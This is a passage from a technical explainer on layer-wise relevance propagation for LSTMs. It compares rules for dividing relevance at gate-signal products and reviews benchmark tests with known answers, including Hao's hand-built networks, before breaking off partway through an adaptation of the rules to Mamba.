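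### Four rules for products

Signal-take-all is one of four product rules that *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* compares. For a product with relevance R, they are:

```
rule              to the gate                       to the signal
signal-take-all   0                                 R
proportional      gate / (gate + signal) · R        signal / (gate + signal) · R
absolute-value    |gate| / (|gate| + |signal|) · R  |signal| / (|gate| + |signal|) · R
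half              R / 2                             R / 2
```

Ding and colleagues introduced the proportional rule in their translation study. *RUDDER* (2018), which uses relevance to trace a delayed reward back to the actions that earned it, also used the proportional rule and proposed the half rule. All four conserve relevance. With a gate of 0.5, a signal of −0.4 and a relevance of 1, they give very different answers:

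| Rule | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional | 5 | −4 |
| Absolute-value | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The proportional rule splits a product's relevance between the gate and the signal as if the network added them. Here they nearly cancel when added, so the shares become very large, although nothing cancels when the network multiplies them. Arras and colleagues had to raise this rule's stabilizer to 0.2 to keep it numerically stable in their experiments on film reviews, compared with 0.001 for the other rules. In this example, a stabilizer of 0.2 would reduce the shares to 1.67 and −1.33 and absorb two thirds of the relevance.

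The absolute-value rule avoids the explosion but still compares the gate and the signal, which have no common scale. For example, if the gate is 1 and the signal is 0.1, the gate receives 91 per cent of the relevance even though it is fully open and leaves the signal unchanged.

Under the half rule, the memory loses half of its relevance to the forget gate at every time step, because each step multiplies the old memory by that gate. This happens even when the gate is fully open and the unit forgets nothing. After ten steps, less than a thousandth of the relevance remains on the memory's own path.

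Any rule that gives relevance to gates also adds steps to the pass, because each gate's relevance has to go back through that gate's own weighted sum of the current word and the previous outputs. A unit's output then collects shares from three sets of gates as well as the candidates. Dividing a gate's relevance among its inputs is awkward because a sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its weighted sum is zero. A half-open gate can therefore hold a lot of relevance while the sum used to divide it is close to zero. A tanh does not have this problem because its output goes to zero along with its input.

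Ordinary backpropagation is sometimes used in place of a product rule, but it does not conserve relevance. Gradient × input credits the gate and the signal each with the whole product, so the total doubles. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* points out that an earlier comparison by Ancona and colleagues handled products this way, and considers its results for recurrent networks inconclusive for that reason. Poerner and colleagues had cited the same comparison as a reason to keep gates out of the backward pass. In later tests on input words, signal-take-all did much better than the other three rules on standard LSTMs.

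### The Taylor argument for signal-take-all

Arras and colleagues first justified signal-take-all in 2017 with the intuition that a gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. If a gate is 0.1 instead of 1, the product that reaches the next layer is ten times smaller, and so is the product's share of that layer's relevance. The gate therefore affects how much relevance the signal receives, but receives none itself. In their 2019 chapter, they added that the LSTM's designers meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves.

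The 2019 chapter also gives a mathematical argument based on deep Taylor decomposition. This method treats a neuron's relevance as a function of its inputs and looks for a root, a nearby point where the function is zero. It then uses the slopes at the root to make a linear approximation of the function at the actual inputs. Each input's relevance is its term in this approximation.

Let u be the weighted sum inside the gate's sigmoid and v the weighted sum inside the signal's tanh. The chapter models the product's relevance as

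```
R(u, v) = σ(u) · tanh(v) · C
```

where C is a constant that makes the model match the actual relevance. For a root at (u₀, v₀), the two terms are

```
gate's term     σ′(u₀) · tanh(v₀) · C · (u − u₀)
signal's term   σ(u₀) · tanh′(v₀) · C · (v − v₀)
```

A sigmoid is never zero, so the function is zero only where tanh(v₀) = 0, which means v₀ = 0. The gate's term is therefore zero at every root. The nearest root has u₀ = u, and the slope of tanh at zero is 1, so the signal's term becomes σ(u) · v · C.

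If the signal is linear, with no tanh, the relevance is σ(u) · v · C, so the signal's term equals the whole relevance and the argument is exact. The same holds for a ReLU signal when v is positive. When v is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, so there is no relevance to divide.

With tanh, the signal's term is too large by a factor of v/tanh(v). The error is about 6 per cent for the weighted sum of −0.42 in the earlier example, but for a saturated signal with a weighted sum of 3, the term is about three times the correct relevance. Signal-take-all gives the signal the correct total instead. For a standard LSTM, the expansion therefore supports giving the gate no relevance, but it does not produce the amount that signal-take-all gives the signal.

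The argument also depends on measuring the gate by its weighted sum, which would have to fall to minus infinity for the gate to close completely. If the gate is measured by its value between 0 and 1 instead, it can come arbitrarily close to zero, and a closed gate makes the product zero just as a zero signal does. The Taylor argument therefore assumes that an explanation should compare the actual signal with no signal while leaving the gate unchanged. This is reasonable if gates only regulate, but less so if a network stores information in them, and some hidden units may influence the target only through other units' gates.

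### How forget gates reduce the relevance of earlier writes

A write made early in a sentence reaches the target through a series of forget gates, and each one shrinks it. The algorithm gives an exact formula for this when relevance returns to a unit only through its own memory. Let m be the relevance of the final cell state divided by its value. Then

```
R(write_T)   = write_T · m
R(c_T₋₁)     = f_T · c_T₋₁ · m
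R(write_T₋₁) = (write_T₋₁ / c_T₋₁) · R(c_T₋₁) = f_T · write_T₋₁ · m
```

The intermediate cell state cancels out. Repeating the last two lines for earlier steps gives, for any step t before the last,

```
R(writeₜ) = (fₜ₊₁ · fₜ₊₂ · … · f_T) · writeₜ · m
```

The relevance of a write is its size multiplied by all the later forget gates and by a factor that is the same for every step. With a constant forget gate of 0.99, a write keeps 82 per cent of its relevance after 20 steps. With 0.9 it keeps 12 per cent, and with 0.5 it keeps about one part in a million.

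Relevance decays at the same rate as the memory itself. A value that has passed through ten half-open forget gates makes up almost none of the final cell state, so its low relevance is correct. Arras and colleagues describe this decay as a problem because only the last few time steps receive much relevance unless the forget gate is close to 1. It is a problem mainly when the network is supposed to give early events full credit, as in tracing a delayed reward.

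Without the final tanh, the formula gives each write the same relevance that Murdoch and Szlam's cell decomposition gives its step. As Poerner and colleagues describe it, cell decomposition takes the memory at step t and applies all the later forget gates, the final tanh and output gate, and the readout weight. The relevance of step t is the increase in this quantity since the previous step. With the tanh, the two methods differ because cell decomposition applies it to each partial memory separately, while LRP applies it once and divides the result.

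In a standard LSTM, the product of forget gates describes only the direct route. A unit can also pass its value to other units through the recurrent weights, and the merge in step 6 adds the relevance that returns this way. An early write can therefore keep substantial relevance even if the unit's forget gate later closes, as long as another unit received the information first. The formula is exact for networks without recurrent weights, such as the quasi-LSTM that Poerner and colleagues tested. The quasi-LSTM computes its candidates and gates from short windows of words, and only the memory connects distant time steps.

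The effects of decay can be hard to distinguish from those of the text's content. In 2017, Arras and colleagues measured where relevance fell in 1,104 sentences of at least 19 words. For most sentiment classes, the second half of the sentence received most of the relevance, and they suggest this is because reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end. For the neutral class, most of the relevance went to the last few words read by each of the two LSTMs, so it was concentrated at both ends of the sentence. Decay alone would produce this pattern, but the study measured relevance for words, so it does not show what individual units retained.

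Liu and colleagues varied the limit on how far back they traced a memory from 2 to 10 updates. On two of their datasets, the explanations improved and then got worse as the limit rose, and on two others shallow tracing worked better. They attribute this to the larger number of events to choose from. Their test measured how well the selected events reproduced the model's prediction, so it doesn't evaluate single units either.

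### A three-step trace

An example with two units shows the whole calculation. To keep the arithmetic simple, the gates are fixed, there are no recurrent weights, and each unit's output equals its cell state. Unit A has a forget gate of 1 and a readout weight of 1. Unit B has a forget gate of 0.5 and a readout weight of 4.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: write | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
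| A: cell state | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| A: relevance of the cell state | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| A: relevance of the write | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B: write | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| B: cell state | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B: relevance of the cell state | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| B: relevance of the write | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The forward pass ends with cell states of 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B. The target is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.2, of which A receives 0.8 and B receives 0.4.

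A's final memory of 0.8 is the sum of 0.6 carried over from earlier and 0.2 newly written, and the relevance of each part equals its value. A's memory doesn't change at step 2, so the full 0.6 of relevance passes back to the write at step 1.

Unit B's final memory of 0.1 is the sum of 0.3 kept from its old memory and a write of −0.2. The kept amount is three times the final value, so it receives three times B's relevance of 0.4, or 1.2, and the write receives −0.8. At step 2, B's memory of 0.6 consists of 0.2 from step 1 and a write of 0.4, so the relevance of 1.2 splits into 0.4 for the memory from step 1 and 0.8 for the write.

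The decay formula gives the same results directly. For B, m is 0.4/0.1 = 4, so the three writes receive 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.4, 0.5 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 and −0.2 × 4 = −0.8. The first two writes are equal in size, but the earlier one passes through an extra forget gate, so it receives half as much.

B's cell state at step 2 has a relevance of 1.2, which equals the entire target, even though B supplies only a third of the target at the end. That memory alone would have contributed 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2, but the negative write at step 3 removed 0.8. A cell state's relevance measures what the memory at that step passed on to the target, and later writes can reinforce or undo that contribution.

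The total relevance is the same at every step. At step 2, the two cell states have a combined relevance of 1.8 and the later writes have 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, for a total of 1.2. The six writes also add up to 1.2, because no write feeds another in this network. At each step, a unit has one relevance for its cell state and another for its write, so an analyst who ranks A and B has to say which one the ranking uses.

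Under the half rule, A's first write would lose half of its relevance at each of its two products with the forget gate, leaving A's memory at step 1 with 0.15 instead of 0.6. The other 0.45 would go to the forget gates, even though they were fully open and changed nothing.

### LSTMs designed to be easier to explain

Instead of adapting the backward rules to the LSTM, one can adapt the LSTM to the rules. The 2019 chapter by Arras and colleagues develops this idea, building on the reward-tracing work in *RUDDER*. Its main design is

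```
candidate    gₜ = α · σ(W_g xₜ + b_g)
input gate   iₜ = σ(U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)
cell state   cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
output gate  oₜ = σ(U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)
output       hₜ = oₜ ⊙ β · tanh(cₜ)
```

where α and β are fixed constants between 1 and 4. The memory starts at zero. Each restriction makes relevance easier to follow but also limits what a unit can do.

| Restriction | Benefit for the explanation | Cost to the network |
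|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | A write keeps its relevance however early it came | A unit cannot clear its memory |
| Positive writes only | Writes cannot cancel, so shares stay between zero and the whole | A unit cannot correct or subtract from its memory |
| Candidates depend only on the current word | Each write's relevance goes to one word | Units cannot pass content into one another's memories |
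| Input and output gates depend only on previous outputs | A word can enter the memory only as content | A gate reacts to a word one step late |

In the trace, unit A almost fits this design, except that a sigmoid candidate can't write exactly zero, only a value close to it. Unit B doesn't fit because it forgets and writes a negative value. A restricted network would have to record the evidence against the target in a separate unit with a negative readout weight. This may make the explanation clearer, since positive and negative evidence would no longer share a memory, but it requires more units.

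A memory that only grows can also drift upwards when the input contains nothing important. To limit this, Arras and colleagues give the candidate a negative bias, typically between −1 and −5. With no input, a bias of −1 still produces a candidate of 0.27 before scaling, while a bias of −5 reduces it to 0.007. They also give the input gate a negative bias. The output gate may have one too, which allows different units to become active at different times. Drift matters because the output still passes through a tanh. Once the memory is large, further writes barely change the output, yet the epsilon rule assigns them relevance in proportion to their size.

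A further version removes the output gate as well as the forget gate. In a standard LSTM, a later word can close the forget gate and erase an earlier word's contribution, or the output gate can hide a contribution until much later. Without either gate, later words cannot change what a write has added to the memory. This suits reinforcement learning, where the aim is to credit an action when it happens. But such a network cannot keep a subject's grammatical number out of its output until a verb is due, which a language model might well need to do.

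The simplest version has no gates. Its memory is a running sum of one term per word, so the backward pass needs no product rule. According to the chapter, such a network can still solve sequential problems because its units can learn biases that specialise them on different time steps. But in the equations as given, each term depends only on its own word, so the final memory is the same regardless of word order. The network could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" unless the inputs also encoded position.

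Signal-take-all may not be the right rule for these designs. The Taylor argument for it assumes that the signal can be zero but the gate cannot. When the candidate is also a sigmoid, neither factor can be zero, so the argument no longer favours the signal. The previous outputs also feed only the gates now, so signal-take-all passes no relevance from one unit to another.

Arras and colleagues show the consequence in a small game on a one-dimensional grid. An agent has to collect a bag and then as many coins as possible. Coins count only after the agent has the bag, and the reward comes at the end. They trained an LSTM without forget or output gates to predict the reward. Signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the bag, because the network had used the bag to open the input gate of a unit that counted coins. The proportional and half rules passed relevance through the gate and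 identified the bag, although a little relevance became trapped at the first time step. The half rule was less of a problem here than in a standard LSTM, where the forget gate takes half of the memory's relevance at every step. The chapter shows only individual sequences from this one simple game, so it doesn't establish how often signal-take-all fails in this way.

According to the chapter, the restricted networks may be able to solve the same problems as a standard LSTM, perhaps with more memory cells, but what they can represent is left to future work. They are an option for someone about to train a network. They offer little for an existing model, because a restricted copy trained on the same data may distribute the computation across its units in a completely different way.

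## What tests with known answers show about the rules

Researchers have tested the backward rules on tasks where they know or can measure which inputs matter. These tests check the relevance assigned to inputs, such as numbers, words or letters. They can show that one product rule works better than another, but not that either rule ranks hidden units correctly. Suppose two hidden units carry the information that "keys" is plural to the verb. If the backward pass gives one unit all the credit and the other none, "keys" can still get the right relevance, because its score is the sum of the relevance that comes back through both units.

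### Adding and subtracting two numbers

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* trained LSTMs to read a sequence of numbers and output the sum or the difference of two of them. Each number sits in one of two input slots, and only numbers in the first slot count towards the answer. The paper trained 50 networks for each task, each with a single hidden unit and 17 parameters. Training used sequences of 4 to 10 steps, and the test used 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps.

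The correct relevance is known because the answer is a sum or difference. Each marked number should receive its own value, negated if it is the second number in a subtraction. The correlation between relevance and input should therefore be 1, except for that second number, where it should be −1. The last column gives the percentage of all relevance that fell on the two marked numbers.

| Method | Addition, first number | Addition, second number | Subtraction, first number | Subtraction, second number | On the marked numbers, subtraction (%) |
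|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.008 | 0.101 | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15 |
| LRP, absolute-value | 0.070 | 0.124 | 0.012 | −0.230 | 15 |
| LRP, half | 0.290 | 0.515 | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42 |
| Gradient × input | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98 |
| Occlusion | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25 |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49 |

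Occlusion replaces one input with zeros and measures how much the output changes. Contextual decomposition, a method for LSTMs by Murdoch and colleagues, splits every value in the forward pass into a part due to one chosen input and a part due to the rest.

Occlusion and contextual decomposition both do well on addition and badly on subtraction. A network can add by summing the numbers in the first slot in any order, but to subtract, it has to treat the same number differently depending on whether another marked number came before it. Every training example had two marked numbers and no input with both slots empty, so occlusion measures the network's behavior on inputs it never learned to handle. Contextual decomposition uses a linear approximation of the activation functions, which the paper suggests becomes inaccurate when the gates are close to 0 or 1.

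The three rules that give relevance to gates fail even on addition. Gates respond to every input, including the numbers the network should ignore, so relevance that reaches a gate can pass to those numbers. The proportional and absolute-value rules put only about 15 per cent of the relevance on the two numbers to be added, the same as an even spread over 13 or 14 steps would.

This is good evidence for signal-take-all in one small network, but a network with one unit has nothing to rank. In their 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues also report that signal-take-all's results get worse when the LSTM has more memory cells. They suggest that larger networks may store the numbers' values partly in the gates, and note that the same can happen when the task is addition and all the inputs are positive. The one-unit result therefore may not hold for larger networks, where ranking matters.

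### Deleting words from film reviews

Nobody knows the correct relevance of each word for the sentiment classifier, but an analyst can delete words and measure how accuracy changes. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* used 1,849 test sentences of at least ten words and deleted up to three words from each. In correctly classified sentences, it deleted the most relevant words first, which should reduce accuracy. In misclassified sentences, it deleted the words with the lowest relevance first, because removing evidence against the true class should increase accuracy.

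The results are on a scale where deleting random words scores 0 and deleting the words chosen by occlusion scores 100. This version of occlusion measures the change in the true class's probability.

| Method | Highest relevance first | Lowest relevance first |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute-value | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half | −3 | 3 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
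| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Occlusion, change in logit | 96 | 50 |

Signal-take-all nearly matches occlusion at finding the words that support a decision, even though occlusion chooses words by almost the same operation that the test then performs. Occlusion needs a forward pass for every word, while LRP needs one forward and one backward pass for the whole sentence. Signal-take-all is much weaker at finding words that count against the true class, as is occlusion when it uses the logit. Part of the gap may come from the target, since a change in probability reflects the scores of all five classes rather than a single logit.

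Deleting words can leave ungrammatical sentences, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the broken grammar. The paper also reports similar results from replacing word embeddings with zeros, but zeroed embeddings are unfamiliar input for the network too.

Another experiment in the paper used hidden values, multiplying each of the LSTM's final outputs by its relevance and plotting the resulting vectors in two dimensions. The plots based on LRP had the clearest structure, but the relevance was for each sentence's true class, so the labels had already influenced the vectors. A plot of whole sentences also doesn't show whether any one unit's score is correct.

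### Mixed documents and verb agreement

Poerner and colleagues avoided deleting words by building tests in which the most relevant word should be in a known place. In their hybrid documents, each made of ten shuffled sentences, the most relevant word should be in a sentence taken from a document of the predicted class. In the subject-verb agreement test, it should be the subject. They also used 188 newsgroup posts in which a person had marked the relevant words.

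These are the success rates for LSTMs, in per cent. The agreement column covers only correct predictions.

| Method | Yelp reviews, 2 classes | Newsgroups, 20 classes | Words marked by a person | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 91 | 79 | 74 | 86 |
| Gradient × input | 81 | 59 | 14 | 73 |
| Occlusion of one word | 74 | 60 | 19 | 86 |
| Cell decomposition | 92 | 77 | 72 | 86 |
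| LIMSSE | 93 | 83 | 76 | 67 |
| Random word | 70 | 22 | 6 | 27 |

Poerner and colleagues introduced LIMSSE, which fits a linear model to the network's scores on short pieces of the text. It does best on newsgroups but poorly on agreement, because its pieces are at most six words long and the subject may be further than that from the verb. LRP is among the better methods in every column, and Poerner and colleagues recommend it for both kinds of task.

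Picking a word at random succeeds 70 per cent of the time on Yelp reviews, so the score of 91 per cent is less impressive than it looks. In the agreement test, always picking the last word before the verb would succeed 66 per cent of the time.

The assumed answers are not always right. In "few if any events in history", the assumed answer is the subject, "events", but "few" is also a good clue that the verb is plural. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparisons between methods more than the absolute scores. When the network predicted the wrong number for the verb, they checked instead whether the word ranked most relevant was a noun with that wrong number. LRP picked such a noun 52 per cent of the time, gradient × input 46 per cent and random choice 12 per cent.

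They used signal-take-all for every gated network, so their results support LRP with that rule but don't compare it with the others.

### When LRP equals gradient × input

On the convolutional networks in the same study, LRP and gradient × input had the same success rates. This was expected because the two methods are equivalent in ReLU networks, though only when the stabilizer is zero. They are also equivalent in networks with max pooling, which passes on the largest of several values.

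For a linear layer, suppose the relevance of each upper neuron already equals its weighted sum zⱼ times Gⱼ, the slope of the target with respect to that sum. With no stabilizer, the epsilon rule then gives lower neuron i

```
Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( aᵢ wᵢⱼ / zⱼ ) · zⱼ Gⱼ  =  aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Gⱼ
```

The last sum is the gradient of the target with respect to aᵢ, so the result is again gradient × input. Biases don't affect this, because zⱼ cancels out even when it includes a bias.

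The two methods can part at the activation function f, as they did at the saturated neuron in the earlier comparison. They agree only if

```
f′(z) = f(z) / z
```

A ReLU satisfies this, since its slope and f(z)/z are both 1 for a positive sum and 0 for a negative one. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) generalizes the backpropagation shortcut described earlier by replacing each slope with f(z)/z. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) also finds, using Taylor expansions, that the two methods are essentially the same in ReLU networks.

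An LSTM breaks the equality in two places. The first is tanh, whose slope at a weighted sum of 1 is 0.42, while tanh(z)/z is 0.76. The second is the product of gate and signal, where the gradient includes the effect of changing the gate but signal-take-all treats the gate as fixed.

Suppose the target is σ(u) · tanh(v), where one input produces the gate's weighted sum u = 2 and another produces the signal's weighted sum v = 1. The target then equals about 0.88 × 0.76 ≈ 0.67.

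| | Input to the gate | Input to the signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gradient × input | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

Gradient × input assigns some relevance to the gate's input, but the relevances it assigns add up to less than the target. If the gate were saturated and v were small, the two methods would give nearly the same results, because the gate's slope would be near zero and the tanh would be nearly linear.

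*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that calculating the epsilon rule as gradient × input involves no division, so it needs no stabilizer. This matters in an LSTM, where the rule would otherwise divide by the memory, which can be very close to zero.

### Hao's hand-built LSTMs

With a trained network, a surprising heatmap could mean that the explanation is wrong or that the network solves the task in a surprising way. Hao removed this ambiguity by setting every weight by hand in four LSTMs that solve their tasks perfectly. Hao tested five methods on them: occlusion, the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients (which average the gradient along a path from a zero input to the actual one) and LRP with signal-take-all and a stabilizer of 0.001.

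| Network | Task | Expected heatmap | LRP's heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counter | Are there more a's than b's? | All letters equally strong, a and b with opposite signs | Zero for any opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's |
| Seven counters | Does the string contain a then b, b then c, c then d, or d then c, possibly with gaps? | Every letter in such a pair | The second letter of each pair but not the first, unless it also completes a pair |
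| Finite-state machine | The same as for the seven counters | Every letter in such a pair | Only the last letter of the string |
| Stack | Which closing bracket must come next? | Strongest on the last unclosed bracket | The right bracket, with weaker scores for other unclosed brackets |

Hao concludes that all five methods failed to produce the expected explanations. However, LRP failed in different ways on different networks, and it was the only method that worked on the stack network.

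#### The counter and rounding to zero

The first network's single unit adds about 0.46 to its memory for each a and subtracts the same amount for each b. Its gates are so saturated that the computer rounds them to exactly 1. Equal numbers of a's and b's therefore bring the memory back to exactly zero, as happens after the fourth letter of "aabbb". The score for "more a's" is the final output, −0.43.

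| | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory after the letter | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0 | −0.46 |
| Relevance with the stabilizer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.43 |
| Relevance without division | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.43 |

The epsilon rule divides the final memory's relevance between the last write and the old memory. The old memory is zero, so it receives no relevance and passes none to the first four letters. The next step would be zero divided by zero, but the stabilizer makes the denominator 0.001, so the program returns zeros without an error.

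The earlier formula for the relevance of a write avoids this problem because the intermediate memories cancel out. With a stabilizer, they no longer cancel. Each write's relevance is multiplied by |c| / (|c| + ε) for its own step and every later step, where c is the memory at that step. With ε = 0.001, this factor is 0.998 for a memory of 0.46, 0.5 for a memory of 0.001, and zero for an empty memory. Running the backward pass as a modified gradient instead, as in the last row of the table, produces the expected heatmap, and the scores still add up to −0.43. The blank scores therefore come from how the program carries out the division, and signal-take-all itself handles this network correctly.

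Hao tested the role of rounding by making the gates less saturated. The test used 1,000 random strings, each with at least one balanced prefix.

| Gate value | Accuracy (%) | Strings with blank scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.982 | 90.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.998 | 99.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.9997 | 100 | 42.1 |
| 0.99995 | 100 | 92.3 |

As the gates approach 1, the memory returns closer to zero and the scores disappear more often.

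#### The seven counters and missing evidence

The second network has one counter for each of the letters a, b, c and d. Three more count the b's, c's and d's that complete one of the four pairs. Only these three directly affect the answer. In "acb", the a raises the first counter, which opens the input gate of the counter for completed b's. The b can then write to that counter.

LRP gives all the relevance to *b*. The signal-take-all rule misses *a* because *a* affects the answer only by opening a gate, not because of rounding. The rule missed the bag in the coin-collecting game for the same reason.

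Gradient × input assigns relevance to the a in "acb" because the gate is not quite fully open. The gate's weighted sum is about 4, so a slightly larger first counter would open it further. In "aacb" the sum is about 34 and the gate's slope is practically zero, so gradient × input misses both a's. Occlusion also misses them, because removing one a leaves the other to form a pair with b.

Giving relevance to the gate would give the a in "acb" a score again, but not a sensible one. The gate's sum of 4 is made up of 54 from the first counter and −50 from the bias, so the epsilon rule would pass the first counter more than 13 times the gate's own relevance.

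Hao also repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter and recomputed the scores until no pair was left. The best possible order deleted 43 per cent of the string on average, compared with 48 per cent for integrated gradients, 62 for occlusion, 64 for LRP, 66 for gradient × input and 96 for random deletion.

#### The finite-state machine

This network solves the same task differently, by implementing a finite-state machine that updates its state with each letter. The state records which letters have appeared so far. The network has one unit for every combination of state and latest letter, and only one is active at a time. Its forget gates are always closed, so each memory lasts a single step. The previous state influences the next one only by opening and closing input gates.

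The closed forget gates stop relevance from flowing back in time through the memory, and signal-take-all stops it from flowing back through the input gates, so LRP assigns all the relevance to the last letter, whatever came before it. Gradient × input also highlights only the last letter, because the gates are so saturated that their slope is zero. In the deletion test, both methods needed 96 per cent of the string, no better than chance. Occlusion needed 53 per cent, because blanking a letter resets the machine to its starting state and shows whether the remaining letters would give the same answer.

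The two networks give the same answer for every string, but their LRP heatmaps differ. For "abcab", LRP highlights the first b, the c and the final b in the seven-counter network, but only the final b in the finite-state machine. This makes sense because LRP follows a network's internal steps, so a word heatmap reflects how the network computes its answer as well as the task.

#### The stack

The fourth network keeps track of unclosed brackets with a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. It stores a round bracket as 1 and a square bracket as −1, and has separate units for the top item, the items below it, the height of the stack and whether the stack is empty.

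When a bracket closes, the network finds the new top item by adding up the items below the old top, with weights that double at each level up, and passing the sum through a very steep tanh. The highest remaining item always decides the sign. For example, if a square bracket with weight 4 is above a round bracket with weight 2, the sum is −4 + 2 = −2 in units of the stored value. The epsilon rule then gives the square bracket 2 times the top unit's relevance and the round bracket −1 times. The square bracket correctly ranks first, but its score is inflated, and the round bracket appears to count against it despite being irrelevant.

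LRP succeeded here because the network carries the bracket's identity through its candidate values and memory. The three gradient methods gave zero everywhere because the steep tanh saturates, which leaves it with almost no slope. Occlusion found the right bracket in some strings but not in others.

### How saturated trained gates are

Hao's networks are extreme, so how far the results apply to trained LSTMs depends partly on how closely those LSTMs resemble them. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, measured gates in LSTMs that predicted the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code. They called a gate saturated if its value was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Most gates in the second and third layers were saturated much of the time, while those in the first layer were saturated much less often. Some forget gates stayed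 above 0.9 almost all the time, so their units could hold a value for very long periods.

A gate of 0.9 is far from the values that caused trouble in the counter, where almost no scores were blank even at 0.982. Exact cancellation also requires writes of equal size and opposite sign, which are natural in a hand-built counter but unlikely in a trained network. Rounding to zero should therefore be rare in practice, and running the pass without division prevents it.

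Trained networks also seem unlikely to work exactly like the finite-state machine. Karpathy and colleagues found no units whose forget gates were consistently closed. But the pattern may depend on how a network was trained. *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* (2018) compared two German-to-English translation models. With ordinary training, the average input gate sometimes stayed below 0.5 even for a meaningful word such as "wrong". With a method that pushes gates towards 0 or 1, the input gates were mostly close to 1 and the forget gates close to either 0 or 1.

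Gradient × input works better when gates are less saturated because it depends on the gate's slope, but less saturation does not recover the evidence that signal-take-all loses at gates.

### What counts as the right answer

The studies also differ in what they require of an explanation. In the arithmetic test, Arras and colleagues left out the separate markers that earlier versions used to indicate which numbers to add, because it was unclear how much relevance a marker should receive. A marker adds nothing to the sum, but the network needs it to select the right numbers.

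The a in "acb" is such a marker. It determines whether b counts, and Hao's expected heatmap assigns it relevance. Signal-take-all passed the arithmetic test partly because that test had no separate marker inputs, and it failed on the seven counters because they depend on one. Crediting b alone is defensible if the aim is to identify which inputs supplied the content of the score, but it leaves out a, which the score also depended on.

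A test's expected answer can also be wrong if it is based on the task rather than on what the network learned. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) trained a one-unit GRU on sequences in which three features were supposed to determine the class. The third feature received zero credit, which was correct because the network had learned to ignore it. Replacing that feature with random values in a million sequences never changed the prediction, while replacing the first changed it 1,956 times and replacing the second changed it 9 times.

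A human's answer can be wrong in the same way. In the newsgroup posts that Poerner and colleagues used, the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A network could reasonably learn the name as a clue to that topic. LRP highlighted it, but the person marking the relevant words did not.

The tests support signal-take-all over the other three product rules for standard LSTMs, as long as the information travels mainly through candidates and memory. The rule's strong results on sentiment and agreement suggest that information from the most important words often travels this way in trained networks. Its omissions could matter more when ranking units. In Hao's seven-counter network, the units that count a's and d's both receive no relevance for "acb", which contains no d. They therefore rank equally, even though the network needs the a counter to get the answer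 right and doesn't use the d counter.

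## Adapting the rules to Mamba and other newer recurrent language models

State-space models are a newer family of recurrent networks with a simpler memory than an LSTM's. Each memory value is a weighted sum of its own previous value and the current input, with no tanh and no recurrent weights from other units. In Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, the weights in this sum change with every word, so the model can store some words and ignore others, an ability they call selection.

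The simple memory makes some of the backward pass easier, but selection brings back the problem of how to handle products. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) worked out LRP rules for Mamba and tested them on words and image patches.

### What counts as a unit

A Mamba layer works on many channels in parallel. Each channel has one input value and one output value per time step, but several memory values, called state entries. For state entry n of one channel, the equations are

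```
state    hₜ[n] = Āₜ[n] · hₜ₋₁[n] + B̄ₜ[n] · xₜ
output   yₜ    = Σₙ Cₜ[n] · hₜ[n]
```

The layer computes the coefficients Ā, B̄ and C from the current input. Ā is between 0 and 1 and works like a forget gate. B̄ scales the input written to the state, and C sets how much each state entry adds to the output. Ā and B̄ depend on a step size that the layer computes for each channel. A larger step size erases more of the old state and writes more of the new input, whereas an LSTM unit controls erasing and writing with separate gates.

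A unit could therefore be either a channel or a single state entry. For a layer with 1,500 channels and 16 state entries per channel, the heatmap has 1,500 rows if the units are channels and 24,000 if they are state entries. The relevance of a channel's memory at one time step is the sum over its state entries. This sum counts nothing twice, because state entries at the same step do not feed into one another, but positive and negative contributions can cancel and be hidden in the total.

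Suppose a channel has two state entries, P and Q, and receives an input of 2 from the first word and 1 from the second. P has Ā = 0.9, B̄ = 0.5 and C = 2. Q has Ā = 0.2, B̄ = 1 and C = −1. The coefficients stay the same for both words to keep the example simple. The target is the channel's final output, 1.4.

| | P | Q | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| State after word 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | – |
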